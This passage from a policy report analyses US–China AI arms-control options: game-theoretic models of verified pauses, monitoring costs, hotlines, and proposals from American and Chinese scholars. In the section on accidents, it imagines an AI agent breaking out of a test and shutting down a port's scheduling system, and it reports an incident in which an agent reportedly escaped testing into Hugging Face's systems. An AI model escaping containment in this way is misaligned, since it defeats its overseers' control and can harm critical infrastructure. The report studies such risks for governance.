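Even if the two governments agreed on how much access to allow, they might have to increase it later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a stricter agreement than Daley's. Under Gan's version, a leading country and a follower both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if either secretly resumes, it will advance faster than it could have at the start.

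In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap narrows. So if only the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every 12. If both countries pause honestly for two years, the gap between them stays the same, but a secret programme could then close it in 5.7 months.

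That catch-up time is the leader's response window. Gan gives both countries the payoffs of an opportunist: 3.2 for advancing while the rival waits, 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. Let d again be the chance of catching a cheat in time, after which both sides race. Cheating does not pay if

3.2(1 − d) + 1 × d ≤ 2.5,

so d must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. This is close to the one third in the earlier game.

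To find the cost of reaching 32 per cent, let m be the average number of times a month that monitors would detect a continuing violation, and w the window in months. The chance of at least one detection within the window is

d = 1 − e^(−mw).

This reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383, so if the window w halves, m has to double. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, and m cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The shortest workable window is 0.383 divided by this limit, or about 6.9 months.

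| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than a race, worth 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but the two countries would rather race than accept the burden of monitoring. If a government needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, this point comes earlier, at month 10.9.

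Gan finds two ways to make the agreement last longer. If the follower matches the leader's safety research and inspectors verify it, the risk of a catastrophe during the pause falls by about a third. This raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting, and cooperation can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never becomes worthwhile.

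When rivals are closer together, the follower needs less time to catch up. If it had as much computing power as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the two could not sustain a pause even at the start, but they could if monitoring cost half as much. Better monitoring tools would therefore matter most between near equals.

### What the dates depend on

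Gan presents these dates as an illustration. Nobody has measured how much the United States or China values control over AI, and the figures for monitoring costs and the follower's progress are also assumptions. The dates change a lot with the inputs. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it holds in any version of the model where the rivals' computing power grows and their visible gap does not.

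Monitoring might be less effective than this analysis suggests, because it assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, that both governments believe the monitors' findings, and that a timely response restores the losing side's position. Even under these assumptions, the 32 per cent chance of detection only makes cheating unprofitable. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which its rival might find intolerable. Each side would also still race if it expected the other to.

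Gan assumes the leader's own window for cheating stays at 12 months. If growing computing power shortened that window too, and a 12-month advance were enough to win, cooperation would end at month 12.4. Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in the main example, a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. The time limit on cooperation therefore matters less if a temporary lead has little value.

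If racing is dangerous enough, the leader's threat to race if the follower cheats may not be believable. The game uses a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe when both countries race. In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, the chance is 80 per cent, and at that level a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

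Gan counts the money and effort that go into monitoring, but not the secrets that inspection reveals. For the United States and China, this may be the most important omission. If lost secrets raised the cost by half, from 27m to 40.5m, the shortest workable window would rise to 10.3 months, and cooperation would end just before month 6.

An agreement could delay a cheat from catching up by limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would cap chip production. Inspectors could check such a cap at a small number of factories, which is easier than searching for hidden data centres. But a cap on chips would not stop secret research into better algorithms, which would also let a cheat catch up sooner.

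## Which route fits which doubt about AI

Limits on chips and training runs address only some of the doubts Washington and Beijing have about each other's AI. A government may also wonder why its rival is racing, or whether an apparent malfunction was an attack. The five imaginary cases below separate these doubts, though a real dispute would probably mix them.

### Two willing states that fear each other

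*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause and work on safety. The American and Chinese governments would be in what the paper calls a "Trust" world if both preferred to postpone AI that can do AI research by itself, but each saw the other filling new data centres with chips. This is a version of the Stag Hunt described earlier.

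Public statements do little to end this fear. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings about losing control of AI from Xi Jinping and other Chinese officials, but an opportunist could issue the same warnings hoping its rival would slow down. Talks between specialists are harder to fake, because officials who say they take a risk seriously would have to explain how they test for it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that such talks can give each side confidence that the other understands the danger, without requiring confidence in its intentions.

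A government that understands the danger may be more likely to want restraint. If 80 per cent of willing governments and 50 per cent of opportunists could discuss testing convincingly, a convincing discussion would raise the estimated probability that a rival is willing from 0.4 to about 0.52. It would not raise the estimate if opportunists were equally well informed, which is plausible because they also do not want their own models to escape.

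Verification would help the two rivals more directly than specialist talks would, because a state willing to hold back needs less trust if it has a fair chance of catching the other cheating. But neither government could learn from talks or inspections what the other's next leader will want.

### One opportunist

If one of the governments would rather win than join a pause, a hotline could still help it avoid accidents but would not stop it from racing. Verification could restrain it if the chance of being caught in time were high enough.

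Neither route removes the wish to win, though a government may change its mind about the danger. Roussel and colleagues value a safe victory at 1 and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs C. Take a simplified version of their game in which the two states are level, a state that races alone always wins, and the loser gets nothing. A joint pause gives each state an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth

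0.85 − 0.15C.

If a government thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as victory is good, C is 1 and racing alone is worth 0.70. If C is 3, racing alone is worth 0.40, and the government prefers the joint pause. Technical talks that convinced an opportunist of the danger could therefore make it a willing state. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, because in this version pausing alone guarantees defeat without removing the risk of catastrophe.

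Roussel and colleagues also describe a "Subversion" world, in which the leading state pauses out of fear and the state behind it races to overtake. If the leader announced its pause, the laggard would learn that it had a chance to catch up. The leader would be safer if it first checked what the laggard was doing.

### An accident that looks like an attack

During a tense week near Taiwan, a Chinese AI agent could break out of a test and shut down the scheduling system of an American port. American officials would then have a few hours to decide whether China had begun an attack. Xiao warns that governments in this position may lack the time and information to tell a technical failure from a hostile act. Xiao describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese open model made by Z.ai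 helped contain it.

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September suits this case well. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, proposes that officials use such a channel only to establish whether an anomaly is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone faked it, and leave blame for later. In the same collection, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University suggests a similar arrangement for AI-generated videos, which would give the two governments a few hours to check a video before responding politically.

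Verification would mostly come too late to help. Inspectors with access to reliable logs might later confirm that the agent had been in a test, which would make the next notice easier to believe. But neither the channel nor the logs could prove that nobody in China had wanted it to escape.

### A secret training run

Suppose both governments have agreed to a compute limit, and one starts a forbidden run at an undeclared military site. A hotline would not reveal the run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends exchanging lists of major data centres, but this would help only if the rival could spot the unlisted site by other means.

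Verification is meant for this case, but it has to detect a secret training run before the run ends. If the run takes three months and monitors have a one-in-five chance of detecting it each month, they have a 49 per cent chance of detecting it in time. Once the run ends, the developer will hold many copies of the model, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

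A state caught with a forbidden AI model might delete it in good faith and still be unable to convince its rival that it had done so, whereas banned missiles could be destroyed in front of inspectors to restore compliance.

### An advance that shows in no data centre

A small team could find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. If it bought no chips and put up no buildings, satellite images and sales records would show no change.

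The two governments could promise to warn each other when a model's abilities jumped, without explaining the method. A government seeking an advantage would stay silent, and even one that wanted to keep the promise might hesitate, because news that such an advance was possible would encourage its rival to look for it.

Inspectors would probably miss the team too. Better methods could also cut the compute needed by more than the two-thirds a year assumed earlier, which would weaken a compute limit faster. Barnett cites estimates ranging from that rate to a sixtyfold fall each year. At the fastest rate, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in under 14 months. If the newest methods were secret, governments couldn't learn from either route how far to lower the limit.

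### When a government does not know what its laboratories have

Developers often discover what an AI model can do only when they test it after training, and they may miss something. A missile, by contrast, does not gain new abilities after an army has counted it. Shoker and colleagues report a concern raised at the 2023 workshop that policymakers would struggle to give other countries assurances about capabilities they did not know existed at home. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises.

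A government's honest declaration can therefore be wrong because the developer has not found a model's ability, or because it has found one and not told the government. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers the second problem for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A company may withhold information unless the law compels it to share, and an institute may not know what to ask for. Companies have more reason to withhold their secrets if they expect them to leak, so a US promise to share more with China could lead American developers to tell the US government less.

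China may know more about some of its models, because its regulators require companies to register and test them. But Sheehan notes that the early rules dealt mainly with controlling information online, so a registered model could still have dangerous abilities that officials had not looked for.

These gaps also make a false declaration about AI less incriminating, because the government that made it can plead ignorance and may be telling the truth. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China is willing at 0.4, then learns that a Chinese model has a capability Beijing had said no Chinese model had. If a willing government would make this mistake 30 per cent of the time, and an opportunist would make the same false statement, through ignorance or deceit, 80 per cent of the time, the chance that China is willing falls to 0.20. By comparison, if a willing government would leave a missile regiment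 out of its declaration only 1 per cent of the time, finding an undeclared regiment would cut the chance to below 0.01.

The two governments could reduce this problem by declaring facts they can establish, such as which tests a developer ran and the results. A limit on training compute also depends less on knowing what a model can do, since inspectors need only count the chips and check their use, but governments still need to know something about models' abilities to choose the limit. Barnett recommends that governments protect whistleblowers, perhaps station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, and require those companies to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks. Each government could do this at home without waiting for the other, and its declarations would then be more useful.

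### If a small lead would be decisive

The fear behind most of these cases is that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy.

Openness about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race to deploy a powerful but dangerous technology. The race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Learning about a rival's capabilities can reduce the danger if the states find they are far apart, because they then compete less, but can increase it if they find they are close, because they then have more reason to cut corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a state that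 is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is weak or only moderately hostile, but may gamble on using it early if it is close behind and very hostile.

The United States and China seem close enough for this to matter. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the abilities of leading American models. An exchange of test results would have confirmed how close the race was.

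Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty about rivals' AI is more dangerous than the arrival of advanced AI, and that a fast race with visible progress could be safer. Her argument is persuasive for rivals who overestimate each other's strength, but weaker for evenly matched rivals who believe that the winner takes everything, because better information would confirm their fear.

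If a lead in AI could be decisive, verification would also have to be better, because under the payoffs given earlier, the more a country stands to gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it. A limit would have to keep both countries well below the decisive level, so that a country that cheated would still be far from that level when monitors caught it.

Two contributors to the same collection give reasons to doubt that a small lead would be so decisive. James Fearon argues that even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. The leading state could not rehearse a first strike against the whole arsenal, and the rival could respond with decoys, dispersal and other means of delivery. This argument is strong for conquest but weaker for economic or political dominance. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe.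 A government that wrongly expected to lose everything might attack its rival's AI facilities, and a published list of data centres would help it choose targets. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power of its AI.

### Technical exchange or limits first

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want American and Chinese specialists to meet regularly and compare ways of testing models and reducing their risks. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for the other's action. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after these exchanges had restored a minimum of trust. Yet they say the talks should not aim at a treaty "or even shared norms", so it is hard to see how the exchanges would lead to limits unless governments changed their aims along the way.

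MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would constrain AI in both countries, but more so in China. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. Sheehan also puts domestic action first and treats binding agreements as a bonus, but says this approach might not be enough.

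*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that technical exchange could help a rival catch up or expose sensitive information. Research on how AI might attack a country's infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

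Even a perfectly safe exchange could weaken the case for restraint. In the simplified game above, a government with C at 3 preferred a joint pause to racing alone, by 0.5 to 0.40. If shared safety methods cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent, racing alone would be worth

0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80,

and the government would become an opportunist. This may be an acceptable price if accidents are the main danger. It is a poor one if the main danger is what the winner might do with its lead.

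Barnett wants governments to prepare now for limits on AI. They would exchange information about data centres and AI capabilities, both to lay the diplomatic groundwork for verification and to judge when restraint had become necessary. They would also track chips, keep chip production concentrated and develop monitoring devices. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that states can accept intrusive checks despite deep distrust, but concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept them for AI today. Barnett argues for urgency because governments could hardly reverse some changes, such as the spread of chips and better algorithms, but admits that nobody can identify the point of no return, so acting now is a precaution.

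Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control suits advanced AI at all. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in the same "dead zone" for arms control as biotechnology and cyber weapons. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by giving it special hardware or a digital watermark. Members would have to comply before they could sell to governments or receive military technology.

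Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest against limits on what AI does. A limit on training compute covers both military and civilian models, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories, and cite the success of Chinese companies despite American chip restrictions. Barnett calls chip production extremely concentrated. Both claims can be true, because Chinese developers can do well with fewer chips while inspectors still count new chips at the few factories that make them. The cartel would also be hard to verify, because a state could disguise a military system by leaving off the watermark.

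Vaynman and Volpe also assume that leads will be short and that breakthroughs will stay visible because private companies make them. Events in 2026 partly support this. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. But Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and by July the US government was restricting a later version to approved American users. Beijing could therefore learn that the model existed but could not test it.

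### Chinese scholars on trust and limits

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, applies to AI the Chinese preference for establishing trust first. When trust is low, formal cooperation on sensitive technology can seem riskier than it is worth. But Xiao thinks AI is changing this reasoning, because its accidents can cross borders whether or not governments trust each other. Limited cooperation would aim to prevent miscalculation, even if it didn't build trust.

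In a more recent article, Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points, which could grow into fuller crisis arrangements. Xiao also asks both governments not to announce sanctions just before they meet. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, thinks difficult verification and a lack of strategic trust will hold back talks on AI and nuclear weapons. Sun would build on the agreement to keep nuclear decisions under human control, first by defining the risks more precisely and inviting other nuclear powers to join.

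Qi is less hopeful about motives, writing that the military competition is more than a security dilemma because both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favour. In this report's terms, each is at least partly an opportunist. Qi still favours communication channels and, perhaps later, limited sharing of test methods. None of these scholars proposes inspecting training runs as an early step. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but their proposals are closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's than to Barnett's.

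### Stepping stone or substitute

Shoker and colleagues think that confidence-building measures can "start small" and develop into formal rules. Officials who already exchange incident reports have agreed on definitions and know whom to call, which would help them negotiate a limit. Confidence-building measures came before formal rules in Europe and between Argentina and Brazil, though improving relations may have produced both the early measures and the later inspections.

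Early confidence-building measures could replace verification, because leaders who can point to a hotline may feel less pressure to accept inspectors. Delaying verification also gives an opportunistic state time to prepare, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips first.

Delay matters more when the chance of verification is disappearing faster. Suppose governments that negotiate now have a 5 per cent chance each year of agreeing on a verified limit, but would have a 15 per cent chance each year after spending three years on technical exchange. Each year without an agreement, there is also some chance that verification becomes impossible.

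| Yearly chance that verification becomes impossible | Chance of a verified limit if they negotiate now | Chance if they spend three years on exchange first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 47% |
| 20% | 21% | 24% |
| 30% | 15% | 13% |

Starting with exchange is better when the window closes slowly, but the advantage disappears as the window closes faster. If the exchange made no difference to the later negotiations, three years of it would cut the top row's chance from 34 to 25 per cent. Governments can avoid much of this loss by tracking chips and testing monitoring devices while they talk.

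The American–Chinese dialogue is too new to show whether it will lead to verification. It would be preparing the way if its specialists began testing monitoring equipment together, or if the two governments exchanged lists of data centres and let each other question the entries. Agreement on what counts as an incident would be weaker evidence, because a hotline needs that anyway. It would be a bad sign if officials cited the dialogue as a reason to refuse limits, or cut funding for verification research after it began.

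Even a later agreement on inspections would not prove that the dialogue caused it, because warmer relations might have caused both. Progress on verifying the subjects the specialists discussed, without progress on equally sensitive subjects they didn't discuss, would be better evidence. Records showing that officials dropped a particular objection after a joint test would be better still.
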